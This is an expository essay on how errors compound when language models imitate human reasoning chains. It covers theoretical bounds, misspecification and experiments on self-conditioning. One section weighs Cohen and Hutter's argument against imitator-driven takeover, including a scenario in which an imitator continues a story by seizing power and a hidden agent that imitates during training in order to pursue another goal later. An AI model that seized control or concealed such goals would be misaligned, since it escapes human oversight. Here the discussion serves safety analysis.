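With r = 0, this reduces to (1−e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, an excursion lasts five steps on average, and the probability of being on track never falls below 95%. In the button game, r = e because only another slip can undo a slip, so the player ends up wrong half the time. Even with recovery, a long enough chain will contain errors, and its decision will be sound only if returning to the track also removes the influence of those errors. Miranda hypothesizes that recovery is most likely in systems with a verifier, a program such as a proof checker that rejects invalid steps so that the model can go back and try again.

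Another objection, from a commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, is that generated text may drift away from the model's training data and still be coherent and true.

### Recoverability

In imitation learning theory, recoverability describes whether errors last. Let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert writes every step after it. A small u means high recoverability. Ross and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the imitator's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε′, where ε′ is the imitator's error rate on the states it reaches itself.

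To see why, we can compare a series of chains. The expert writes all of the first chain. In the second, the imitator writes step 1 and the expert writes the rest. In the third, the imitator writes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the imitator writes the whole chain. With each change, the imitator takes over one more step, starting from a state that its own earlier steps produced. It departs from the expert at that step with probability ε′ on average, and a departure adds at most u to the total error because the expert writes every later step. The T changes together add at most uTε′.

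This bound replaces a factor of T with u, but it also replaces ε with ε′, which can be much larger. In the button game, an expert who could see all the earlier pictures would press the right button straight after a slip, so u is 1. Over 100 rounds with ε = 0.01, the imitator presses the wrong button in 28.7% of the states it reaches, so ε′ is 0.287. The bound is therefore 1 × 100 × 0.287, or 28.7 mistakes, the same number as in the table. To benefit from recoverability, the imitator must learn what the expert would do after a slip, which is the purpose of DAgger.

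How large u is depends on the task. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both may misstep equally often, but the walker on the field can recover with the next step, while the one on the ridge may fall. Ross and colleagues observe that u stays small if the expert returns within a few steps to roughly where it would have been without the mistake. For example, if each later step by the expert halves the effect of a slip, the total cost is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2. If a single wrong step can spoil all the others, u is as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends reading T in the T²ε bound as the number of steps over which one mistake can propagate, which may be much less than the length of the chain.

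In written reasoning, u depends on whether the person who takes over can see that something is wrong. The error in the Mars water budget can be corrected through most of the chain, since someone who took over right after the slip at step 3 would fix it with one extra step. Once the decision had gone out and the lander had left, nothing they wrote would help.

A false premise can be much harder to recover from than a slip, even at the start of a chain. Suppose the imitator wrote at step 2 that the next supply ship comes after 50 days, when the real figure is 500, and no other line contradicts this. An expert who took over at step 3 without knowing the schedule would accept the figure, multiply correctly, add the usual reserve, and arrive at 12,000 litres where the crew needs 120,000. The expert's help would make almost no difference, because the expert would be reasoning from the same text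 as the imitator. An expert who looked up the schedule could repair the chain in one step, so u depends on what the expert knows or can check as well as on the text.

The answer also depends on what we count as a cost. Ross and colleagues point out that u is at most 1 if the cost is the number of steps at which the imitator disagrees with the expert. The chain with the false date then contains one mistake, since every later step is what a person would write in that state. If we instead count the steps whose figures are wrong because of the date, the mistake lasts from step 2 to the decision. An imitator can therefore disagree with people at only a few steps, even in the states it reaches itself, and still lead them to send a tenth of the water.

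## When a long chain can stay close to human reasoning

The T²ε bound gives the worst case for a given per-step error ε, but it doesn't specify how ε depends on the length of the training chains. Longer chains contain more information about the expert, and if ε falls fast enough as they get longer, the total error doesn't grow quadratically with length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives conditions under which this happens.

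### Fitting whole chains

Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss selects the model with the smallest sum of −log π(a|s) over all the steps in the expert's chains. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the sum for one chain is −log of the probability that the model gives to the entire chain. Although the loss is computed one step at a time, training therefore selects the model that makes the expert's whole chains most probable.

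Foster and colleagues measure closeness between whole chains by the squared Hellinger distance. If P(x) is the probability that the expert writes chain x and Q(x) the probability that the imitator does, the distance is

D² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

where the sum runs over all possible chains. It is 0 when the probabilities agree and 2 when the expert and the imitator never write the same chain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained imitator satisfies

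D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Π is the model class, the set of models that training could produce, and |Π| is the number of models in it. The number of expert chains in the training data is n, and δ is the probability that those chains happen to be misleading. With a million models, 100,000 chains and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.0004. The chain length T doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound is the same for chains of ten steps and ten thousand.

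The proof starts with a wrong model Q whose distance from the expert P is D². For a chain x drawn from the expert, the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) is 1 − D²/2. For n independent chains, the average of the product of these roots is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). Q can be selected over P only if it makes the data at least as probable as P does, which means the product is at least 1. The probability of that is at most the product's average. With |Π| models, the probability that any model at distance D² or more is selected is therefore at most |Π|e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for D² gives the bound. The proof treats each chain as a single sample, regardless of its number of steps.

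This is consistent with the example of the imitator that misreads gallons with probability Tε and then gets every step wrong. Its chains differ from a person's with probability Tε, and the new bound limits Tε as a whole. If chains get longer while n stays the same, training has to reduce ε in proportion. The expected number of wrong steps is T times the probability of misreading, so it grows linearly with T.

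Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert always writes the same step in a given state, the imitator's expected total reward is at most 4R·D² below the expert's, where R is the largest total reward a chain can earn. If only the final decision counts, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the chain's length. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows linearly with length. Older analyses gave quadratic growth in that case.

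### What the guarantee assumes

The expert must be in the model class, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert's probabilities exactly. Without this condition, called realizability, the proof would compare the wrong models with an expert that training could never select.

The model must also use the same parameters at every step. If it had a separate set for each step, with k options per step, the class would contain kᵀ models and log|Π| would be T·log k. The bound would then depend on length again, and with a reward at every step it would again grow quadratically with length. Language models meet this condition because one network produces every token.

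Even so, the bound is weak for large models. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If we count every setting as a separate model, the bound drops below its trivial value of 2 only after about 11 billion chains. Large networks usually learn from far less data than this count suggests, so the weakness of the bound mostly reflects how crude the counting is. We can therefore use the result to learn how the error depends on length, but not how large the error is.

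The bound also assumes that the questions in training and in use come from the same source, and D² is an average over those questions. If one question in a million concerns a settlement on Mars, the imitator could get every such question wrong and D² would hardly change. The bound limits the harm from an imitator's own earlier steps on familiar kinds of question, but it doesn't cover a question unlike any in the data or a chain longer than any demonstration.

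The choice of loss matters too. Instead of using logarithmic loss, training could minimise the number of steps at which the model disagrees with the expert. Foster and colleagues show that this works equally well if the expert and every model in the class are deterministic and training finds the exact minimum. If training misses the minimum by a little, the resulting error can again grow with length, whereas under logarithmic loss a small miss adds the same small amount at any length.

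Foster and colleagues note that their results extend to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, but D² can be much harder to keep small there. If the expert always picks one exact force and the imitator always picks a slightly different one, D² is 2 however small the difference. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in control problems of this kind an imitator's error can grow exponentially with length, even when the expert and the system it controls are stable. The paper contrasts this with imitating discrete tokens, where error grows at most polynomially. The proof covers smooth imitators that have seen only the expert's runs. The paper also shows that behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. These results don't directly address latent reasoning, but they are a reason not to assume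 that errors in vectors grow as slowly as errors in words.

### Experts who vary

Imitation is harder when people don't all write the same next step. Suppose half of people choose one method at step 1 and half choose another, and every later step goes better with one of the methods. To estimate this proportion to within x, an imitator needs a number of training chains proportional to 1/x². If its estimate is off by x, it loses up to x at each of T steps, or up to xT in total. To keep the total loss fixed as chains get longer, the imitator must reduce x in proportion to 1/T, so the number of training chains it needs grows like T².

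Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. For an expert who varies, their bound on the lost reward has a leading term proportional to

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices change the reward it can expect. They show that σ² is never more than R². With a reward at every step, R is T, and the number of chains needed for a fixed total loss can grow quadratically. No other method does better in every case, even if the expert also labels the states that the imitator reaches. The growth becomes linear again if no single step changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount, which is a form of recoverability.

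If we score only the decision at the end of a reasoning chain, R is 1 and σ² is at most 1, so the error bound doesn't depend on the chain's length. The error does shrink more slowly than before, like 1/√n instead of 1/n. Even with a reward at every step, the average loss per step doesn't grow with T. Longer chains need more data in this case because keeping the total loss fixed over more steps requires a smaller average loss per step.

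Asking the expert for help can still reduce the data needed, for a reason unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first step is very complicated and the second is simple. Behaviour cloning has to learn the first step well, which may take an enormous number of chains. A learner that can ask the expert what to do after its own first step needs only a few, because it can correct a mistake at step 2 without having learned step 1 well. They call the example somewhat contrived. Something similar may hold for human reasoning, where people start a problem in many different ways but agree on how to fix a unit error.

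### Walking robots and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks, scaling the rewards so that the total didn't grow with length. In each task, the expert was a neural network, and the imitator was a network of the same design with random starting parameters.

The researchers varied the length of demonstrations from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider, where a player shoots at enemies. The imitator's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. In a third task, steering a car around obstacles on a grid, the shortfall rose a little with length.

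The fourth task was the closest to language. A small GPT-2 language model was given the start of a string containing three kinds of brackets and had to close them all in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator failed more often on longer strings. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings make the task harder, so the expert needs a more complex network and the imitator has more to learn. As evidence, they report that a measure based on the size of the expert's parameters rose with length, much more than it did for the car. The explanation fits the theory, but this measure is only a stand-in for complexity, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of a harder task from the effect of accumulating errors. Human reasoning is probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a long argument usually has more unresolved points to keep track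 of than a short one.

All four experiments also satisfied realizability by design, because the imitator had the same architecture as the expert. Spencer and colleagues had already warned about this kind of setup in imitation learning research. They found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the field's standard benchmarks once the model was flexible enough, and concluded that those benchmarks could not show how errors compound in practice.

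### When no model matches the expert

Misspecification is the case in which no setting of the model reproduces the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how much worse the trained model can then be than the best one available. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(trained model) ≤ C × D²(best model in the class) + sampling error,

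where the sampling error vanishes as the data grow. They call C the approximation factor. If C is 1, training eventually finds a model as good as the best. They show that for logarithmic loss C can grow in proportion to the length of the chain, however much data there is.

In a hypothetical example, chains have 1,000 steps and training must select one of two imperfect models. Model A writes just what people write, except with a notation that appears in one human chain in 10,000. It gives each step of a chain in that notation a tenth of the probability that people give it. Model B handles the notation, but in a fifth of its chains it misreads American gallons as imperial ones, which people never do.

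Logarithmic loss penalises A by log 10, about 2.3, at each of 1,000 steps in the rare chains, which averages 0.230 over all chains. It penalises B by −log 0.8, or 0.223, in every chain. With enough data, training therefore selects B, even though B's squared Hellinger distance from people is 0.21 and A's is at most 0.0002. If the chains had 100 steps, A's average penalty would be only 0.023 and training would select A. The longer chains raise the penalty for A's rare failure above the penalty for B's common one, although they don't make either model worse at following people in ordinary cases.

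A different method, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from the ρ-estimator in statistics, would choose correctly. It compares models in pairs and limits how much any one chain can count. In the example, each ordinary chain counts about 0.056 in favour of A, while a chain in the odd notation counts at most 1 in favour of B and is nearly 10,000 times rarer. The researchers prove that this method keeps C below a constant at any length, so the training data contain enough information to avoid the growth. But the method is impractical for large networks because it has to search over pairs of models and score entire chains.

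Changing the loss doesn't solve the problem if the new loss still adds up one term per step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any such method there are cases in which C grows at least linearly with T. This theorem is weaker than it looks, because in the cases they construct the best model's error is 2⁻ᵀ, which stays tiny even when multiplied by T. The linear growth for ordinary logarithmic loss doesn't depend on such tiny errors.

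They also show that, for a simplified class of language models with fixed features, no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can keep C below every power of T, provided a standard cryptographic assumption holds. This doesn't rule out a factor such as √T. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, they give an algorithm that learns K steps at a time and cuts the factor to about T/K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K. These results describe the hardest cases, and nobody knows how close human text comes to them.

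Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, dispute that the growth is inherent to step-by-step prediction. They prove that the approximation factor stays near 1 at any length when we measure distance by the KL divergence between whole chains, which logarithmic loss minimises. The error from limited data then grows linearly with T, and they show that no method can avoid this. They prefer this trade-off because more data can reduce sampling error but not approximation error.

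Both results are correct, and the two models show how they differ. B is slightly closer to people by KL divergence, at 0.223 against 0.230 for A, so favoring B is not a training error. But A's chains go wrong far less often. KL divergence is the better measure for compressing human text. For reasoning that ends in a decision, how often the decision is wrong matters more, and the growth with length is a real problem by that standard.

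### Which case human reasoning falls under

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited data. C is their upper limit on how many times more often the imitator reaches a state than the expert does, and u is how much one wrong step worsens the outcome if the expert takes over afterwards.

| Regime | Can the model match the expert? | Limit on the ratio of states | Extra cost under behaviour cloning |
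|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | None needed | Falls to zero |
| Goldilocks | No | C | At most the smaller of CuTε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | None | Up to T²ε |

They argue that in the Hard regime, only consulting the expert again will prevent quadratic growth. In the Goldilocks regime, a learner can get back to growth of order Tε with stored demonstrations and a simulator that shows which states the learner would reach. They speculate that many practical problems are of this kind. Written reasoning needs no special simulator, since running the imitator generates its states.

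Much human reasoning never reaches the page. A person who writes "allow a fifth for reserve" may be remembering a past expedition that the text doesn't mention. But an imitator of text only has to match the written chains. After any given text, some fraction of people would write each possible next step, whatever they were privately thinking, and multiplying these fractions along a chain gives the exact probability of the whole chain. A model that uses the entire text and is flexible enough could represent all these fractions. Hidden thoughts make people look more variable, so this is the case of the expert who varies. These thoughts cause misspecification only if the model ignores part of the text, as a robot controller does when it uses only the latest camera image.

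They do cause another problem. Suppose people planning a Mars mission look up when the next supply ship comes and write down the true figure. An imitator without the schedule could write "500 days" exactly as often as people do across all missions, and its chains would be indistinguishable from theirs, but its figure for any particular mission would still be a guess. The guarantees cover only scores that depend on the question and the text, so they don't cover whether a figure agrees with an unwritten fact about the world.

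Limited capacity implies misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a model that is too small to represent the distribution of all text on the internet. Some steps in human reasoning took a great deal of thought, and a network that does a fixed amount of computation per token cannot reproduce all of them. On these grounds, no current imitator is strictly in the Easy regime, though how far outside it they are has to be measured.

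Some evidence suggests that the gap is noticeable. If an imitator matched people's whole chains, its uncertainty about the next word would stay as steady along its own text as along human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the uncertainty of two earlier models, including GPT-2, rose as they generated text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) repeated the measurement with newer models, averaging over 5,000 generated samples at each position, and found that uncertainty again rose with length. On encyclopaedia articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, while on programming problems it rose somewhat less in the larger models. Rising uncertainty proves a mismatch over whole chains, but it doesn't show whether limited capacity or limited data is the cause. Also, none of these texts is a chain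 of reasoning towards a decision.

It is just as uncertain whether the ratio of states has a useful limit. People occasionally make and correct nearly every kind of mistake in drafts, forum threads and marked homework, so few states are strictly impossible for them. But a very high limit, such as a million, would be almost as unhelpful as having no limit.

### Imitating what one cannot do

A misspecified imitator has to differ from people somewhere, and the measure of closeness determines where. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A person trains a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses at the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail exactly as a person does. By many natural measures, the robot's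 best imitation is to fail every time.

We can check this with the squared Hellinger distance. If the robot fails with probability f and otherwise stacks slowly, the only behaviour it shares with the person is failure, so the distance is 2 − 2√(0.05f). This is 1.90 if the robot fails 5% of the time, as the person does, and falls to its minimum of 1.55 if the robot fails every time. Logarithmic loss would lead to the same choice. If the robot could manage a fast stack once in a thousand attempts, training would put all the remaining probability on failure, because the person never stacks slowly and so putting probability on slow stacking would not reduce the loss.

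Similar cases occur in written reasoning. A person with a calculator writes the product of two eight-digit numbers in a single step. A model might need to write out the long multiplication to get the product right. If it skips those steps to stay close to the human text, it will write a plausible but wrong sixteen-digit number.

We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that there is no guarantee that an imitator "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that we shouldn't want one. He suggests falling back on maximising a score, such as a rater's judgement of how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, though this brings back some of the risks that imitation was meant to avoid. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for control tasks. If a learner can't avoid making some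 mistakes, it has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. It also helps the learner to practise in states reached by good strategies that it can carry out, since it may be unable to carry out the expert's.

### Acts that no human has performed

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction, mainly because it would likely imitate humans well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept humanity's extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to distinguish from one.

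Imitating people well has to mean staying close to them over whole chains of the imitator's own steps, not just having a low error rate on states that people wrote. Even if the total variation distance between the imitator's chains and people's is only 0.01, an act that no human performs could still have a probability of up to 1%. Over a million chains, that could mean 10,000 such acts. So an imitator can be very close to people by an ordinary standard without being safe in the sense that Cohen and Hutter need.

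The theory also gives them some support. An inequality that Foster and colleagues use implies that the imitator's probability of any act is at most D² plus twice the human probability. For an act that no human performs, the bound is D², which under their conditions is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n for chains of any length. Training on more human chains would push this bound towards zero without anyone having to name the act in advance. Very rare events require a great many chains, though. To get the bound below one in a billion with a class of only a million models and δ = 0.01, we would need about 37 billion. Under misspecification, D² need not approach zero at all.

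All these figures are upper limits, and Cohen and Hutter have a good reply to them. Taking control of the world would require a long series of skilful, coordinated steps, and an imitator in an unfamiliar state is far more likely to make an ordinary mistake, such as writing a bad water budget. Something would have to steer its errors towards a takeover. Most of the six arguments they examine propose such a mechanism, usually a part of the network that pursues its own goal, and they try to show that each argument fails.

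One of the mechanisms starts with an imitator's own earlier steps. In a scenario that Cohen and Hutter draw from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, an imitator treats its recent output as the opening of a tale about a superintelligent AI and continues the tale by seizing power. They answer that the author being imitated is still human. A human author can describe a character who takes over the world but cannot write a plan that would work, so a good imitation couldn't either. This assumes that the imitator still writes as people do after its text has turned strange, which is the point in doubt. But for the takeover to work, the departure from human writing would also have to produce a competence that no human author has, and nothing about compounding errors makes that likely.

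Cohen and Hutter also dispute the argument that a network might contain a hidden agent that imitates people during training in order to pursue a different goal later. They reply that during training, such an agent's only useful contribution would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually replace the agent with something simpler. They say their argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

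Their case is therefore more persuasive as a prediction of what imitators are likely to do than as a guarantee. It also covers only acts that people never perform, and people do sometimes send an expedition out with too little water. If they make that mistake in one chain in 1,000, the same inequality gives an upper limit of 0.002 + D² on the imitator's rate. With a D² of 0.01, that limit is twelve times the human rate.

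## What language models do with their own earlier steps

How far an imitator strays after a mistake depends on what it does with its own earlier steps. Researchers have tested this on language models since 2019. Two early studies of models that continued Wikipedia articles reached opposite conclusions.

### The dispute over recovery

By 2019 researchers had proposed many remedies for exposure bias, yet most developers still trained language models by teacher forcing. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested how much harm exposure bias does. If a model's own text makes its later writing worse, the model should write better when it continues human text. They gave a model the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 100 more words from either the real article or the model's own continuation. The model wrote the next 20 words, and the researchers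 scored these by measures such as how many short word sequences they shared with human articles.

Using human text as the prefix instead of the model's own text improved the scores by about 1% at most, and the advantage hardly grew as the prefix got longer. Paid raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave the writing an average of 3.61 after 60 words of human text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's. The gap was larger for how well the new words fitted the prefix (3.93 against 3.80), but a clumsy prefix could lower that rating by itself.

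The researchers then replaced 30% of the words in the human prefixes with random ones. This lowered the scores by around 10%, so the model did depend on the earlier text. But the effect faded when they let the model write for a while before scoring its output. Given a scrambled biography of an air force officer, the model continued with orderly sentences about wing commanders and victories. The researchers called this self-recovery and suggested that it keeps exposure bias from getting worse as a text gets longer.

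Arora and colleagues disagreed in 2022. They gave a small GPT-2 model the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each passage to a length of up to 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, served as the expert. The researchers summed the small model's errors on its own text, measured by log(o/p), and divided the total by its average error ε on human text. The result grew close to quadratically with length, whereas it would have grown linearly if errors did not build up.

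The build-up depended on how the program picked each token from the model's probabilities:

| How the program picked tokens | Error beyond ε per token | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable token each time | 61% | 0.90 |
| The best of five running candidates (beam search) | 70% | 0.81 |
| A random draw in proportion to the probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| A random draw among the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
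| A random draw with the probabilities made more even | 25% | 0.16 |

Human text scored 0.03 for repetition. When the model always chose the most probable token, one continuation repeatedly stated that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December. Every row uses the same model, so ε is the same and the differences must come from the states the model reached. The rule for choosing tokens also contributes, though, because people don't always choose the most likely word.

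The experiment also showed why perplexity, the usual test of a language model, misses this problem. Perplexity is measured on held-out human text, so a model can improve its score without getting better at continuing its own text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average −log p on the human text, which equals ε plus a constant. It had a correlation of 0.9997 with ε but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text.

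The two results are closer than they look. Even with near-quadratic growth, an excess of 61% means that the total error was 1.6 times what a steady rate would give. The T²ε bound would allow several hundred times as much at these lengths. He and colleagues also stopped at 100 words, and if the 39% excess for plain random draws built up evenly over 512 tokens, it would be only about 8% after the first 100.

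The studies also measured different things. The 2019 scores mainly measured whether the new words looked like human text in general, and as He and colleagues point out, a model that ignored all earlier words would pass such a test. In a second experiment, they used a larger model as the expert and compared its next-word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on its output. The disagreement was at most about 3% greater on the small model's own text. But they measured it by distances that have a fixed maximum. The later study used log(o/p), which has no maximum, so a few very strange states can dominate its total.

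The 2022 study compared a general model with one that specialised in Wikipedia, so some of the "error" was a difference in subject matter and style. The specialised model had also learned by teacher forcing, so its probabilities for strange text may not be a good guide to what a person would write.

A more serious limit for reasoning is that both studies were about prose. The model that recovered from a scrambled biography went back to writing fluent sentences, but this doesn't show that a model can recover from a reasoning error, because flawed reasoning can be fluent throughout, as the water budget for Mars was.

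### Running sums

Sinha and colleagues chose a task in which each step has a right answer. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

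Each turn is scored as correct if the model updates its own previous answer correctly, even if that answer was wrong. Suppose the true total is 57 but the model has replied 60, and the next word is worth −10. A reply of 50 then counts as correct, although the true total is now 47. A fall in this score therefore means the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

The researchers tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the errors came from keeping a running total while doing both.

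Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. This could be because the record of earlier turns gets longer, and models often do worse with long inputs, or because the record contains more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies in the same format, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the record contains no errors, any decline since turn 1 must come from its length. Any difference in accuracy at turn 100 between records with different shares of errors must come from the errors.

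Both causes mattered. With an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less, and three with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect. The more errors the record contained, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, even in these three models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

These models replied without writing out their reasoning. Qwen3 models can also run in a "thinking" mode, where they write long reasoning before each reply. In that mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the record contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

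The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and so may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The other is that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each new turn depends less on the previous ones. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. This fits the second explanation, as does the finding that deleting all but the most recent turns helped a model without the thinking mode.

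Prompting Gemma3 models to work step by step did not have the same effect. They still got worse as errors in the record increased. However, they were trained differently from the thinking models, and their earlier reasoning stayed in the record, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

If reinforcement learning is responsible, a thinking model might also cope with errors in the middle of a long chain of its own reasoning, but it might not if the deletion is responsible, because an uninterrupted chain has no earlier working for the program to delete. The experiment put errors in earlier replies and didn't test errors in the reasoning under way.

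Written reasoning clearly helped models handle longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't manage more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are for 2025 systems and are a poor guide to how far later ones would get.

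A running sum is also much simpler than most reasoning. It has only one correct next step, while a person planning a settlement could continue in several sound ways. The researchers planted the wrong totals instead of using the model's own mistakes, and the model earned no credit in the whole-task score for noticing and fixing a mistake. They say their results describe current models and might change with training.

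The researchers examined annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks to see whether something similar happens in more realistic work. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that need research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. An agent may also keep repeating a bad search for other reasons.

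### Copied answers and lost counts

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models and found that performance on eight reasoning tasks fell by 10–20%. The new attempts tended to contain errors structurally similar to those in the old ones. Outside feedback did not fully remove the effect, even when combined with nothing else, and neither did a model's own correct judgment that the earlier attempt had failed. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) separates the effects of errors and length in long written answers. Changing whether a model's earlier statements were correct changed how many later ones it got right, and greater length did further harm when correctness was held fixed.

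Sometimes a model repeats an earlier wrong answer. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models a question after a conversation in which the model appeared to have already answered it wrongly one or more times. On 43 geometry problems, these wrong answers lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. For three small open models, one earlier mistake lowered performance by 10–42%, depending on the model and test, and five lowered it by 24–62%.

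Most of the wrong answers matched the planted one. On difficult science questions with four options, a model that chose wrongly for unrelated reasons would match the planted answer about a third of the time. After five planted answers, between 65% and 94% of the wrong choices made by seven open models matched it, and after ten, between 75% and 99% did. The researchers had picked the planted option at random, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake the model was prone to. Reliably solving a problem beforehand gave a model little protection.

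Sinha and colleagues measured fresh mistakes on new questions, which are different from copied answers to the same question. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated several such failures within one task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, kept a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to write the record's number, copy a code, add two figures and copy a random token. If the code had appeared earlier, it had to flag the record as a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs.

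The model never got the record number wrong in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for codes and sums stayed at roughly 0.4–0.5% per step. Mistakes about duplicates, however, rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some late mistakes were failures to recognise codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, which by design could occur only late in the run. In others, the model mistook new codes for duplicates, which became more common as the list of old codes grew.

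To check whether earlier errors had caused the rise, Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake in the run. The error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. With so few errors this is weak evidence, but it suggests that accuracy can fall late in a task even when the model has made no earlier mistakes.

In another experiment, Serval changed one record number in the model's history to a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each later step followed correctly from the one before, as 116 follows 115, so the scoring method of Sinha and colleagues would count no new mistakes. The water budget went wrong in the same way after "per person" dropped out. When Serval stated the true number before each new record, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

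Even without a planted error, the model lost count in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, but its error rate on codes and sums didn't measurably increase. Once the model had lost count, it rarely recovered. These results come from one small model on one artificial task, so the rates are unlikely to carry over to other systems. But they do show that an overall success rate can hide failures with different causes.

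Language models can complete some long tasks without going wrong. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. A slip anywhere in such a calculation almost always changes the final fingerprint, so a correct result means the chain was essentially perfect. The paper presents this result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. But the method made steps more reliable by repeating basic operations and taking the most common answer, and every step followed an exact recipe, which people reasoning about a new problem seldom have.

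### Unfamiliar text or a careless author

There are two possible reasons why an error in a model's earlier steps would cause later errors. The model may perform badly on text unlike its training data, or it may be doing what it was trained to do. Someone who has made three mistakes on a page is likely to make a fourth, so a model that predicts human text well should predict another mistake.

A calculation shows how strong this second effect can be. Suppose that nine in ten authors are careful and make an error at 1% of steps, while the tenth is careless and makes one at 30%. The chance of an error at the first step is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. If that step is wrong, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 77%, and the chance of an error at the next step rises to 23%. If the first ten steps are all correct, the chance of an error at the next step falls to 1.1%.

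An imitator that predicted these authors perfectly would therefore show self-conditioning without performing worse than they do. Its error rate, averaged over all its chains, would be 3.9% at both step 1 and step 1,000.

Suppose the imitator also makes slips of its own, which add one percentage point to the chance of an error at every step. It treats each of these slips as further evidence that the author is careless, an inference that would be correct if a human author had made them. As a result, the average error rate rises from 4.9% at step 1 to 5.1% at step 2 and keeps rising, even though the imitator's added error is still one point.

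*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) studies a related problem. It points out that a model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves can also be used to play chess, but that predicting an expert well usually doesn't produce an equally capable player. One reason is that the model's implicit prediction of who made the earlier moves affects its next moves. The abstract, as given by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, calls this "predictor-policy incoherence".

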